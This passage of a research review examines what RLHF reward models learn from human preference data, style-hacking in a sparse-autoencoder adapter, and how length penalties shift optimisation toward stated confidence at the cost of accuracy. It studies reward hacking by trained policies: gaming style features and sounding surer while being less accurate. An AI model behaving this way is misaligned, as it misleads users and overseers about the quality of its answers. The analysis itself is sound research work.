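| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points (−48), direct and practical answers (+36), emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
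| Reddit | Anecdotes and encouragement (+10), a definite answer (+8), informal language (+7) |

Some preferences reverse between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the predicted win rate in the Reddit and Chatbot Arena data but lowered it in hh-rlhf. A reward model trained on a mixture of these datasets could learn a compromise that matches none of them, or learn to score jokes differently depending on the kind of prompt.

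The effect of formatting on Chatbot Arena looks much larger in Movva and colleagues' regression than in Arena's own, where headers, lists and bold text hardly mattered once length was held fixed. One likely reason is that Arena's regression also includes the strength of the two models. If stronger models format more, leaving out model strength makes some of their advantage look like an effect of formatting. Movva and colleagues warn that their features correlate with choices and need not cause them. But a reward model's input doesn't include which model wrote an answer either, so it may well learn the larger association.

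Community Alignment contains a clearer case of a misleading association. Its annotators strongly rejected answers that stressed sustainability, although 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model could learn to penalize the topic everywhere, including on questions about recycling, and a policy could then gain reward by avoiding the topic even where it is relevant.

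The researchers tested how much one such preference affects a reward model. Many of the refusals that Chatbot Arena voters disliked were correct, because the requests were toxic. A reward model trained on these votes chose the right answer on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, where guessing would give 25%. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest raised the figure to 46.2%, and accuracy on other subjects did not measurably change. The votes came from two releases totaling about 240,000 votes before filtering, so a small part of the data had determined how the reward model treated refusals. The researchers did not train a policy on either reward model.

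Bullet points had the largest average effect in Community Alignment, but annotators also disagreed about them more than about any other feature. The researchers estimate that 18% preferred paragraphs. A policy that turns every answer into a list would gain reward and serve most of these annotators, but it would make answers worse for those who prefer paragraphs.

### How much the features predict

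To see how much the 32 features miss, Movva and colleagues compared them with an ordinary reward model, a fine-tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters. They scored both by AUC, the probability that a predictor scores a random pair in which A won higher than a random pair in which B won. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

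| Dataset | AUC, reward model | AUC, 32 features | Improvement recovered | Implied share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% | 86% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% | 60% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% | 50% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% | 45% |
| hh-rlhf | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% | 10% |

The last column, which is not from the paper, converts the features' predictive power into the share of a reward gain they would supply together. If score differences within pairs are roughly normal, and the features predict choices only through what they have in common with the reward model, then the recovered fraction is close to the correlation between the features' predictions and the reward model's. Under weak, ideal optimisation, the share of the gain is the square of that correlation. The features recover 67% of the predictive power on average but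 would supply only about 50% of the reward gain, so half of the gain could remain unexplained.

The low figure for hh-rlhf probably reflects the method more than the annotators. On the helpfulness part of the same data, Sharma and colleagues' 23 features predicted choices almost as well as a large reward model. In that study, GPT-4 compared the answers directly, whereas the autoencoder works from embeddings of the answers without the prompt. These embeddings lack much of the information needed to predict choices. A regression on all 1,536 embedding dimensions reached an AUC of only 0.647, and adding terms for how the prompt and answer interact raised it to 0.674.

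Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, because preferences on them may depend on correctness, which embeddings are unlikely to capture. Their results therefore don't cover this kind of correctness, which matters a great deal in practice. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) also criticizes methods of this kind for learning features separately from the reward, so the features need not be relevant to preferences, and for usually giving each feature the same weight on every input. With a single weight for uncertainty, such a method can't distinguish an honest "I don't know" from an evasion.

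### Twenty-one kinds of preference

Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had GPT-4o suggest why the person preferred the winning answer in each of 18,319 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Merging trivial variants left 4,469 different reasons, such as "single-line lambda function" and "effective hook". GPT-4o grouped these into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the comparisons. Clarity was the most common, at 48%, followed by thoroughness (39%), accuracy (29%), conciseness (15%) and relevance (15%).

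The researchers report that the 21 categories capture more than 89% of the variation in preferences between people, but this figure is the fraction of the 4,469 reasons that fall into those categories. It doesn't measure how well the categories predict a choice, and GPT-4o was given the outcome of each choice before explaining it. Almost any winning answer can be called clearer than the losing one, so a category such as clarity, which contains 474 of the original reasons, can cover half of the data without predicting much.

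A check with 50 human raters has a similar weakness. The raters saw a pair of answers, learned which one had won, and picked plausible reasons from a list. They selected the reason generated for that pair more than 70% of the time and chose "other reason" only 8.35% of the time. This is good evidence that the reasons sound right to people. But the raters were explaining someone else's decision, and the original voters may have responded to length or bold text without noticing.

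Movva and colleagues' features recover most of a reward model's predictive power on Chatbot Arena, while Vodrahalli and colleagues' categories show that people can describe most preferences with a short vocabulary. A short vocabulary could still cover many separate habits, just as "formatting" covers headings, lists, bold text and tables.

### Few features in the data, many in the gain

Even if a few features explain the choices in preference data, a few features may not be enough to explain what RLHF does with those choices, for several reasons.

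A dataset with four active features per pair can have many more in total, because the active features can vary between pairs. The responses in one pair may differ in tone and formatting, while those in the next differ in whether they are refusals and how specific they are. A policy trained on all the prompts can gain reward from all of these features, so a gain that involves few features on each prompt can still be broad overall.

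The policy's own answers also vary in different features from the answers in the dataset's pairs. Refusals have the largest effect in the Chatbot Arena results, and they occur in 16% of the pairs because the answers come from many different models. If a base policy almost never refuses, optimisation has almost no refusals to remove, so the preference against refusals contributes almost nothing to the reward gain.

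The most serious difficulty is that a reward model's score includes its errors. Suppose the score is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. One part depends on four features that fully determine annotators' preferences, and the other consists of a thousand small errors unrelated to any preference. The four features then predict annotators' choices better than the reward model does, because they leave out the errors. But under weak optimisation the errors account for half of the reward gain, spread over a thousand features, and no analysis of the preference data alone would detect them.

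The number of features in a score also depends on how researchers build the model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features taken from the middle layer of a Llama model. They fixed the number of active features at 3/64 of the layer's width, which is 192 out of about 65,000 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Researchers chose both this number and Movva and colleagues' four, so neither is a finding about human preferences. Movva and colleagues found that more features did not improve prediction, but on Community Alignment, raising the total number of features from 32 to 128 increased the number of distinct, well-described ones from 24 to 72.

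Named features also leave out most of the variation between answers. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model list reasons for preferring one answer over another and condense them into 15 dimensions. These captured about 6% of the variance between the embeddings of language-model responses, or 14% of what the best possible 15 dimensions would have captured. Much of the remaining variance may come from subject matter, which is not a reason to prefer one answer over another, because the researchers compared responses drawn independently from the whole collection. Still, a policy can change its answers in far more ways than the 15 named dimensions describe, and will do so if the reward model scores those changes highly.

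Preference data that rewards many features could also produce a gain concentrated in one, if training moves that feature much faster than the others. This seems to have happened with length in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, so the features have to be measured in the tuned model.

### An adapter that steers features

Ferrao and colleagues did this by training a small adapter to adjust the features directly. They froze all the weights of Google's Gemma 2 chat models, in versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and attached the adapter at layer 12. For each token, the adapter uses the model's activations to select which sparse features to strengthen or weaken. The autoencoder converts these adjustments back into ordinary activations, which the rest of the model processes as usual. Anything the adapter learns is therefore recorded as changes to a known list of features.

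They trained the adapter with SimPO on answers to UltraFeedback prompts. SimPO uses no reward model and no KL penalty. For each pair, let m be 10 times the difference between the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer and that of the rejected one. The loss is

−log σ(m − 5),

so training tries to raise m well above 5. A model that finds the two answers equally probable per token has m = 0 and a loss of 5.01. The reward model ArmoRM had ranked the answers, and in tests on matched pairs of answers it almost always preferred bold text. Some attraction to style was therefore already present in the labels.

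A language model sorted the features into categories by reading short descriptions of them. "Style" features concern things such as punctuation, lists, code layout and document structure, and "alignment" features concern things such as ethics, honesty, safety and flattery. The researchers then cancelled the trained adapter's changes to the features in one category and measured the loss again. In a separate experiment, they trained new adapters that could not change any style features.

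| Condition | Loss, 2B | Reduction kept, 2B | Loss, 9B | Reduction kept, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.99 | – | 6.09 | – |
| Trained adapter | 2.58 | 100% | 2.46 | 100% |
| Alignment features switched off | 2.63 | 99% | 2.67 | 94% |
| Style features switched off | 5.12 | 42% | 3.21 | 79% |
| Both switched off | 5.45 | 35% | 4.10 | 55% |
| New adapter, style forbidden | 3.90 | 70% | 2.62 | 96% |

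Training lowered the 2B model's loss by 4.41, and switching off the style features reversed 2.54 of that, or 58%. In the 9B model, it reversed 0.75 of 3.63, or 21%. Switching off the alignment features reversed 1% of the reduction in the 2B model and 6% in the 9B model. The percentages are calculated here from the published losses.

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation relies disproportionately on style, which they call "style-hacking". The comparison with alignment features supports this, especially at 2B. But the style category contains 15,391 features in the 2B model and 1,889 in the 9B model, and the adapter adjusts an average of 95 and 58 features of all kinds at each token. The 2B result is therefore concentrated in one category but could still be spread across many features within it. The researchers also found that the adapter used a small set of features far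 more than the rest, with a long tail of features it rarely used.

It is also unclear whether style features contributed more than their share of activation would predict. The researchers divided each category's effect on the loss by its number of features, which makes the average style feature 37 times as important as the average alignment feature at 2B and about six times as important at 9B. But this counts a feature that rarely activates the same as one that activates constantly. On three benchmarks, style features carried 46% to 53% of the total activation in the untuned 2B model and 16% to 21% in the 9B model, close to the 58% and 21% of the loss reduction that depended on style. The match may be a coincidence, because the benchmarks contain different text from the preference data, but it suggests that the "style" category covers about half of what the layer represents in the 2B model.

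Style's share of the 9B model's reduction also depends on the alignment features, rising from 21% to 39% when they are already switched off. In both models, a good part of the reduction comes from neither category. With style and alignment features both switched off, the 9B adapter keeps more than half of its reduction.

### Carried by style, but replaceable

The last row of the table seems to conflict with the ablations. Style accounted for 58% of the 2B model's loss reduction, yet an adapter that could never use the style features achieved 70% of the reduction, rather than the remaining 42%. In the 9B model, excluding these features made almost no difference to the final loss.

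The results are compatible because ablation shows only which features the finished adapter depends on, not what training could achieve without them. When the researchers switched style off, other features compensated for about half of what was lost in the 2B model and about four fifths in the 9B model.

The SimPO loss helps explain how this can happen. For example, a pair might start at m = −1, where the loss is 6.00. If training raises m by 8 through style features, which are easy to adjust, and by 1 through other features, the pair ends at m = 8 with a loss of 0.05. Switching style off afterward returns m to 0 and the loss to 5.01, which undoes 83% of the reduction. If style is unavailable from the start, the loss stays high for longer, so training keeps adjusting the other features until they have raised m by 7. The loss then ends at 0.31, a reduction 96% as large as the original.

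The other features had little effect the first time because style already separated most of the answers. At m = −1, raising m by a small amount lowers the loss by almost the same amount. At m = 8, the same increase lowers the loss by only a twentieth as much, so training makes little further change. The adapter's training also penalised the total size of its adjustments. If two features could separate the same answers, this penalty favours the one that needs the smaller adjustment and leaves the other close to zero.

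A feature can therefore account for most of a gain without being necessary for it. Forbidding an exploited feature may leave most of the gain in place, with other features producing it instead. Something similar happens in full RLHF. When Lamparth and colleagues penalised length, the policy expressed more confidence. Whether the replacement is an improvement has to be checked separately. Without the style features, the 2B adapter scored 60.1% on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, compared with 56.1% for the standard adapter. The 9B adapter gained less than a point, which is within the margin of error. On school mathematics, forbidding the style features lowered the 2B score from 7.1% to 2.0% and raised the 9B score from 0% to 18.6%.

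### How closely the adapter resembles ordinary tuning

The adapter's answers show that it does not behave like an ordinarily tuned model, so these results are limited evidence about preference tuning. Ferrao and colleagues compared the models on AlpacaEval, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Length-controlled win rate | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.48% | 34.71% |
| Trained adapter | 0.98% | 0.20% |
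| New adapter, style forbidden | 2.93% | 5.57% |

Much of the trained adapter's output is barely readable. When asked about actors who started on Broadway, the steered model ran words together ("Here'sanextensivelistof"), put bold markers throughout the answer and switched into other languages. The adapter most strengthened the same features for questions about Broadway, state names and 1920s music, and the descriptions of those features mention legal proceedings, the start of a document and mathematical notation.

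SimPO's loss could fall while the steered models' answers collapsed because it is computed on existing answers, not on what the model generates. It depends only on the gap between the probabilities of two answers, so it can improve even if both become much less likely. There is also no KL penalty to keep the model near its old behaviour. The 58% and 21% are shares of a reduction in this loss, not of a reward gain. Nobody scored the steered models' own answers with a reward model, and the score might well have fallen.

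Ordinary SimPO tuning of the full 9B model reached a loss of 2.74, slightly worse than the adapter's 2.46, but the model's score on school mathematics rose from 75.7% to 77.8%, while the adapter's fell to zero. The two models had learned very different things despite their similar losses. In the smaller model, however, full SimPO tuning also hurt mathematics, cutting the score from 53.5% to 4.4%.

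The style adjustments probably caused some of the collapse. The 9B adapter without style features won 5.57% of comparisons, while the standard one won 0.20%. The two reached nearly the same loss, so weaker optimisation can't easily explain the difference. Both adapters were still far worse than the untuned model.

Errors in the feature labels cause a separate problem. One of the researchers labelled 300 features for each category by hand and found that the automatic classifier had missed 25 of the 94 style features in the 2B sample and 44 of the 67 in the 9B sample. "Style off" in the 9B model therefore left about two thirds of the style features working, so the 21% figure is probably too low. The same errors weaken the evidence that style was replaceable, because the 9B adapter could still use most of the style features. The 2B result is more reliable in this respect. The researchers' sensitivity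 analysis accounts for features wrongly included in a category, but not for those the classifier missed. In its worst case, a style feature still matters about 22 times as much as an alignment feature at 2B and three times as much at 9B.

Even with style features forbidden, the adapter's answers in the published examples still have headings, bold text and bullet points. The adapter acts on one layer, and the frozen layers after it can produce formatting on their own. The 70% and 96% therefore show that the loss can fall without the labelled features, but not that it can fall without formatting.

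Even the starting loss is uncertain for the smaller model. The researchers also added one fixed vector to the activations at every token, and the loss was 5.69 at a tenth of full strength and 5.66 at full strength. The small difference suggests that the loss would be about 5.7 without the vector, but the paper reports a loss of 6.99 for the untuned model and doesn't explain the gap. If the true starting point were 5.69, style would account for 82% of the reduction instead of 58%, and the adapter without style would achieve 58% of it instead of 70%.

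Differences between the two model sizes are equally hard to interpret. The 2B adapter had about 65,000 features and the 9B adapter about 16,000, and the 2B adapter's penalty on adjustments was ten times as strong. A stronger penalty encourages an adapter to rely on a few features that incur little penalty, so the drop from 58% to 21% need not mean that larger models depend less on style.

Ferrao and colleagues suggest comparing their adapter with an analysis of how a fully tuned model differs internally from its base model. That analysis would examine the model people actually use. However, full tuning can create features that the base model's autoencoder never learned, and a new autoencoder trained on the tuned model may divide the old features differently.

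## What happens to the gain when length is penalised in training

Ferrao and colleagues' adapter could lower its loss considerably without the labelled style features, but its answers were too garbled to show whether a usable model could do the same. Penalising length during RLHF is a more realistic test. Two 2026 studies tried it with the same reward model and got very different results. In one, chat models improved as much as under ordinary training, although their answers hardly grew longer. In the other, answers became shorter, but the model became more confident and less accurate.

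Researchers have tried to separate length from quality since at least 2023, when *Loose lips sink ships* proposed a way to do it while training the reward model. ODIN, a 2024 method by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, separated the two within the reward model's architecture. Also in 2024, Park, Rafailov and colleagues adapted DPO to control for length. Others altered the preference data or adjusted the scores of a finished reward model. Singhal and colleagues' changes to PPO had mixed results.

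### Dividing the reward instead of subtracting from it

The usual penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each token, so a policy can raise its reward by writing less even if the answer is useless. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, penalties of this kind lowered the reward for the task itself at every strength tested. The paper's alternative, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), divides the reward by a factor that grows with length. If answer i in a GRPO group has reward R_i and length ℓ_i, and the group's mean length is ℓ̄, the rescaled reward is

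R_i / (1 + α·ℓ_i/ℓ̄),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. At α = 0.33, the setting for mathematics, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one twice as long keeps 60% and one half as long keeps 86%. An answer with a reward of zero gains nothing by being short. To choose α, the researchers looked for the largest value at which a top-scoring answer of average length would almost always stay above the group's mean, so that training would still reinforce it.

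For chat, α was only 0.00133, so doubling an answer's length from the average lowers its reward by about 0.13%. This small penalty can still matter because of how the researchers scaled the reward. They subtracted the reward model's score for a reference answer from its score for the new answer and passed the difference through the function σ, which flattens out near 1. Once an answer scores far above the reference, raising its score further adds almost nothing to the reward, so even a slight length penalty can outweigh the gain.

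The rescaling rule implies that, for small changes, extra length pays only if it raises the reward model's score by more than about

α·Δ(ℓ/ℓ̄) / (1 − R),

where Δ(ℓ/ℓ̄) is the extra length as a fraction of the group's mean. For an increase of 40% of the mean, the score has to rise by 0.001 points at R = 0.5, by 0.05 at R = 0.99 and by 0.5 at R = 0.999. The penalty therefore becomes more important as the policy improves, which fits the training curves: under GR³, answers first grew longer and then became shorter again.

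The table shows the results for two sizes of Qwen3, both used without a separate reasoning stage.

| Policy | Arena-Hard | Tokens | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B, standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B, GR³ | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
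| Qwen3-8B, standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B, GR³ | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With GR³, the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its average answer grew by seven tokens. Standard GRPO reached 90.6 with answers twice as long, so the extra text brought no advantage in the judge's scores.

The training reward also rose about as far with GR³ as with standard GRPO. By this test, the reward gain did not depend on longer answers. But σ can shrink large differences in the original scores. A policy five points ahead of the reference gets a reward of 0.993, and one eight points ahead gets 0.9997.

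### The judge's other preferences

The average length stayed the same, so a preference for longer answers can't easily explain the 15.6-point gain, but other preferences might. The Arena-Hard scores had no correction for formatting, and language-model judges can strongly prefer bold text and lists. The chat models were evaluated only on tests scored by a judge, so a more confident tone or heavier formatting could have raised their scores without making the answers more accurate.

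The AlpacaEval results are some evidence against the explanation that the model learned a habit judges like everywhere. Such a habit should have raised both scores, but the 8-billion-parameter model gained only 5.6 points on AlpacaEval. If both scores are read as win rates, that is a gain of 0.23 in log-odds, compared with 1.34 on Arena-Hard. The training prompts came from Arena's collection of human votes, so they may have resembled Arena-Hard's prompts more than AlpacaEval's. The two benchmarks also use different baselines and judging procedures, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

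GR³ also did well on mathematics, where scores don't depend on a judge's taste. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model solved 52.4% of problems from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, before training. It solved 57.1% after standard GRPO and 60.1% after GR³, with 28% fewer tokens than standard GRPO. The rule can therefore shorten answers without making them less accurate. But this experiment rewarded correct answers, so the policy could not replace length with formatting or confidence, as it could with a learned reward model.

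### Length control with a test that needs no judge

In a later experiment, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026, *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*) trained Qwen3-4B and the larger GLM-4.7-Flash on 13,000 open-ended prompts, using the same reward model as in the GR³ chat runs. They tested the models on three benchmarks. A program scored one of these, IFBench, by checking whether the model followed instructions. A GPT-4.1 judge scored the other two, which covered hard chat prompts and creative writing.

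The QGLAS paper compares its method with GR³. GR³ changes the rewards before computing each answer's advantage over its group, so it can turn a positive advantage negative. Suppose a group has two answers, one scoring 0.80 and the other 0.78, and the first is three times as long. At α = 0.3, their rescaled rewards are 0.55 and 0.68, so training discourages the answer that originally scored higher. This reversal could not happen if the longer answer were correct and scored 1 and the shorter one were wrong and scored 0.

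Weng and colleagues applied GR³ to stored groups of answers and found that it reversed the sign of the advantage in 11.7% of cases with graded rewards, and in 0.3% after they converted the same rewards to zeros and ones. QGLAS avoids reversals by computing advantages from quality alone. Among answers with a positive advantage, it then gives a bonus to those that are shorter than average. The bonus is larger when their scores are close together.

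| Policy | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
| No length control | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| GR³ | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash before training | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 6,571 |
| No length control | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 4,780 |
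| QGLAS | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 4,904 |

QGLAS produced answers about a third shorter than ordinary training did, and kept 102% of Qwen's average gain and 98% of GLM's. GR³ kept 76% and 70%, respectively. For Qwen, these averages mostly reflect creative writing, which supplied 91% of the combined gain without length control. On hard prompts, QGLAS kept 88% of Qwen's gain and GR³ only 27%.

Sign reversals explain part of the difference. When Weng and colleagues set every reversed advantage to zero and trained again, GR³ kept 87% of Qwen's gain at about the same length.

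The loss under GR³ seems to conflict with the earlier chat results, but the setups differed. Weng and colleagues used α = 0.3, over 200 times the earlier chat setting. They also compared each answer with the median answer in its group, so typical rewards stayed near 0.5 and the penalty did not become more important as the policy improved. Their token counts include the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so the shortening may have removed some useful reasoning. At α = 0.1, the mildest setting they tried, GR³ kept 94% of the gain with answers 17% shorter.

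The IFBench scores are more worrying than the difference between the two methods. Ordinary training raised every judged score but lowered GLM's IFBench score from 53.0 to 40.1 and Qwen's from 29.2 to 26.9, and length control lowered these scores a little further. When Weng and colleagues trained Qwen on ratings from a language model instead of the learned reward model, its IFBench score rose to about 33, so the loss seems to come from this reward model rather than from reinforcement learning in general. QGLAS preserved nearly all of the judged gain, but the resulting policies were still worse than the starting models at following instructions that a program could check. A gain that survives length control can therefore come with a loss in an important part of the true reward.

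### A penalty that cost accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues found a larger loss in factual accuracy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta chat model, with GRPO on UltraFeedback prompts and subtracted

λ × (number of tokens)/100

from each reward, with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They ran each setting with four random seeds. At λ = 8, an answer 34 tokens longer has to score 2.7 points higher to earn the same reward.

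As λ rose from 0 to 8, mean length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. Mean stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The model's confidence also predicted correctness less well. The probability that it was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change.

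Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the base model's level, so RLHF in general probably did not cause the changes. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence, a failure they call reward bias substitution. This is plausible because the reward model scores direct wording higher than hedged wording.

Sounding surer doesn't explain the fall in accuracy, and the unchanged MMLU score suggests that the model had not forgotten facts. It may have learned to answer before working through the question, which would lower accuracy more when it has to produce an answer than when it can choose from a list. In that case, brevity could have caused both the errors and the loss of hedges, even without a reward for confidence.

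### How removing one reward moves another feature

A length penalty can raise confidence without changing the reward for it, as an example with two features shows. Suppose length and confidence, measured in standard deviations across the base policy's answers to a prompt, have a correlation of −0.5 because hedging makes answers longer. The reward model adds 1 point for each standard deviation of length and 0.5 for each standard deviation of confidence. If the features are normally distributed and t = 1, the ideal policy changes each feature's mean by that feature's weight plus the correlation times the other feature's weight.

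| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0 |
| Length term removed | −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25 | 0.5 |

Under the original reward, the preference for length exactly cancels the preference for confidence, so confidence stays at the base level. Removing the reward for length raises confidence by half a standard deviation. In the Llama runs, confidence likewise stayed flat without a length penalty and rose with one. The same calculation can explain a loss of accuracy. If longer answers are more often correct, with a correlation of 0.3, removing the length term lowers accuracy by 0.3 standard deviations compared with ordinary training.

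The direction depends on the sign of the correlation. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, removing the length term would lower confidence by half a standard deviation, so a length penalty can also reduce a second exploited feature. Lamparth and colleagues' formal definition counts any change in an untargeted undesirable feature as redirection, even a decrease. A penalty that reduced both padding and flattery but left the true reward unchanged would therefore count as bias substitution, though most people would call it harmless or even useful.

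Flattery may behave as confidence does in the example. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and been judged at fault by other users. Answers that endorsed the person were 124.5 characters shorter than the others, after controls for model and prompt. At roughly four characters per token, the strongest penalty in the Llama runs would give such an answer an advantage of about 2.5 points. Yet the penalty did not measurably change how often the Llama policy gave in to users in a sycophancy test. When the researchers asked models for a yes-or-no verdict, the length difference was only 15 characters and not statistically significant. The risk may therefore be limited to open-ended advice.

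### Why a fixed set of answers cannot certify a correction

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can guarantee the correction will work in training, even if the developers know each answer's true reward, its features, and its scores before and after the correction.

The proof constructs four base policies while keeping the test set and both versions of the reward model the same. Every test result is therefore identical in all four cases, but training turns out differently:

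- the true reward rises and no other undesirable feature changes
- the true reward rises, but another undesirable feature changes too
- another undesirable feature changes and the true reward does not rise
- the true reward falls although no other undesirable feature changes

This is possible because the effect of training depends on how features vary together in the base policy's own answers. In the example above, the correction raises confidence if the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, leaves it unchanged if the correlation is 0, and lowers it if the correlation is +0.5. A test set written by other models can look the same in all three cases.

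The theorem shows that a test can mislead, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. The problem is also smaller when the fixed answers come from the base policy, because a researcher can then weight them by exp(t·r) to estimate the outcome of ideal training. However, benchmarks for reward models normally use answers from other models.

A second theorem shows that researchers can distinguish the four outcomes by measuring the answers of policies trained with and without the correction. This is almost true by definition, because those measurements define the outcomes, but making them still requires a good measure of the true reward and a list of the features that might change. In practice, Lamparth and colleagues recommend using best-of-n or a short training run with at least two different base policies, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

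Their re-tests of two published corrections show that the problem occurs in practice. One correction, the local-regression method of Huang, Qiu and colleagues, nearly removed the pooled correlation between score and length but left four reward models favouring shorter answers within prompts. On school mathematics, all five reward models favoured longer answers after the correction. Best-of-n selection with the corrected scores lowered the length-controlled win rate in two cases and raised it in two others, and in one case it lowered mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points.

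The other correction, by Fein and colleagues, uses a linear probe to find and remove length information in the reward model's activations. It improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models, though it too did harm in at least one setting.

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward biases and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. Twelve measured an improvement in the policy's answers but did not track a stated set of other features. The GR³ chat results do not rule out substitution either, because a judge's score can rise even if the answers' confidence or accuracy changes.

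### An experiment to decide between the results

The two studies used the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, so that cannot explain the difference between them. Almost everything else differed.

| | GR³ chat runs | Lamparth and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
| Prompts | Arena conversations | UltraFeedback |
| Form of penalty | Divides the reward, relative to the group's mean length | Subtracts a fixed amount per token |
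| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00003 |
| Training steps | 400 | 600 |
| Main measures | Judged chat quality and length | Factual accuracy, stated confidence and length |

The results may not conflict. The GR³ policies could have become overconfident and less accurate without the judge detecting it, and the penalised Llama policy might have done well on Arena-Hard. If the difference is real, the form of the penalty is an obvious possible cause, since the argument for GR³ implies that subtracting a fixed amount per token will damage the answers. But the covariance argument applies to any change in the reward for length, so dividing the reward may not prevent substitution.

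Researchers could settle much of this by training both Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on the same prompts with no penalty, with a subtracted penalty and with GR³. They would adjust the two penalties until the answers were equally long, because otherwise a difference in results could come from a penalty's strength rather than its form. They would then measure every policy's score from the original reward model, judged chat quality, TriviaQA and IFBench results, stated confidence and formatting counts. They should also ask the unpenalised policies to answer more briefly, to show how much accuracy a model loses from short answers alone. With four seeds for each condition, the experiment would need 24 training runs, or roughly 4,000 to 6,000 hours on a single H800 GPU, based on the running time Weng and colleagues report for their Qwen runs.

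If subtracting the penalty causes the accuracy loss, Llama should keep its TriviaQA accuracy under GR³ and lose it under the subtracted penalty. If brevity itself is the cause, both penalties should lower accuracy, and so should the instruction to be brief. If the starting model matters most, Llama should lose accuracy under both penalties and Qwen under neither. If the GR³ policies win more chat comparisons while their accuracy falls, the two studies will have found the same effect with different tests.
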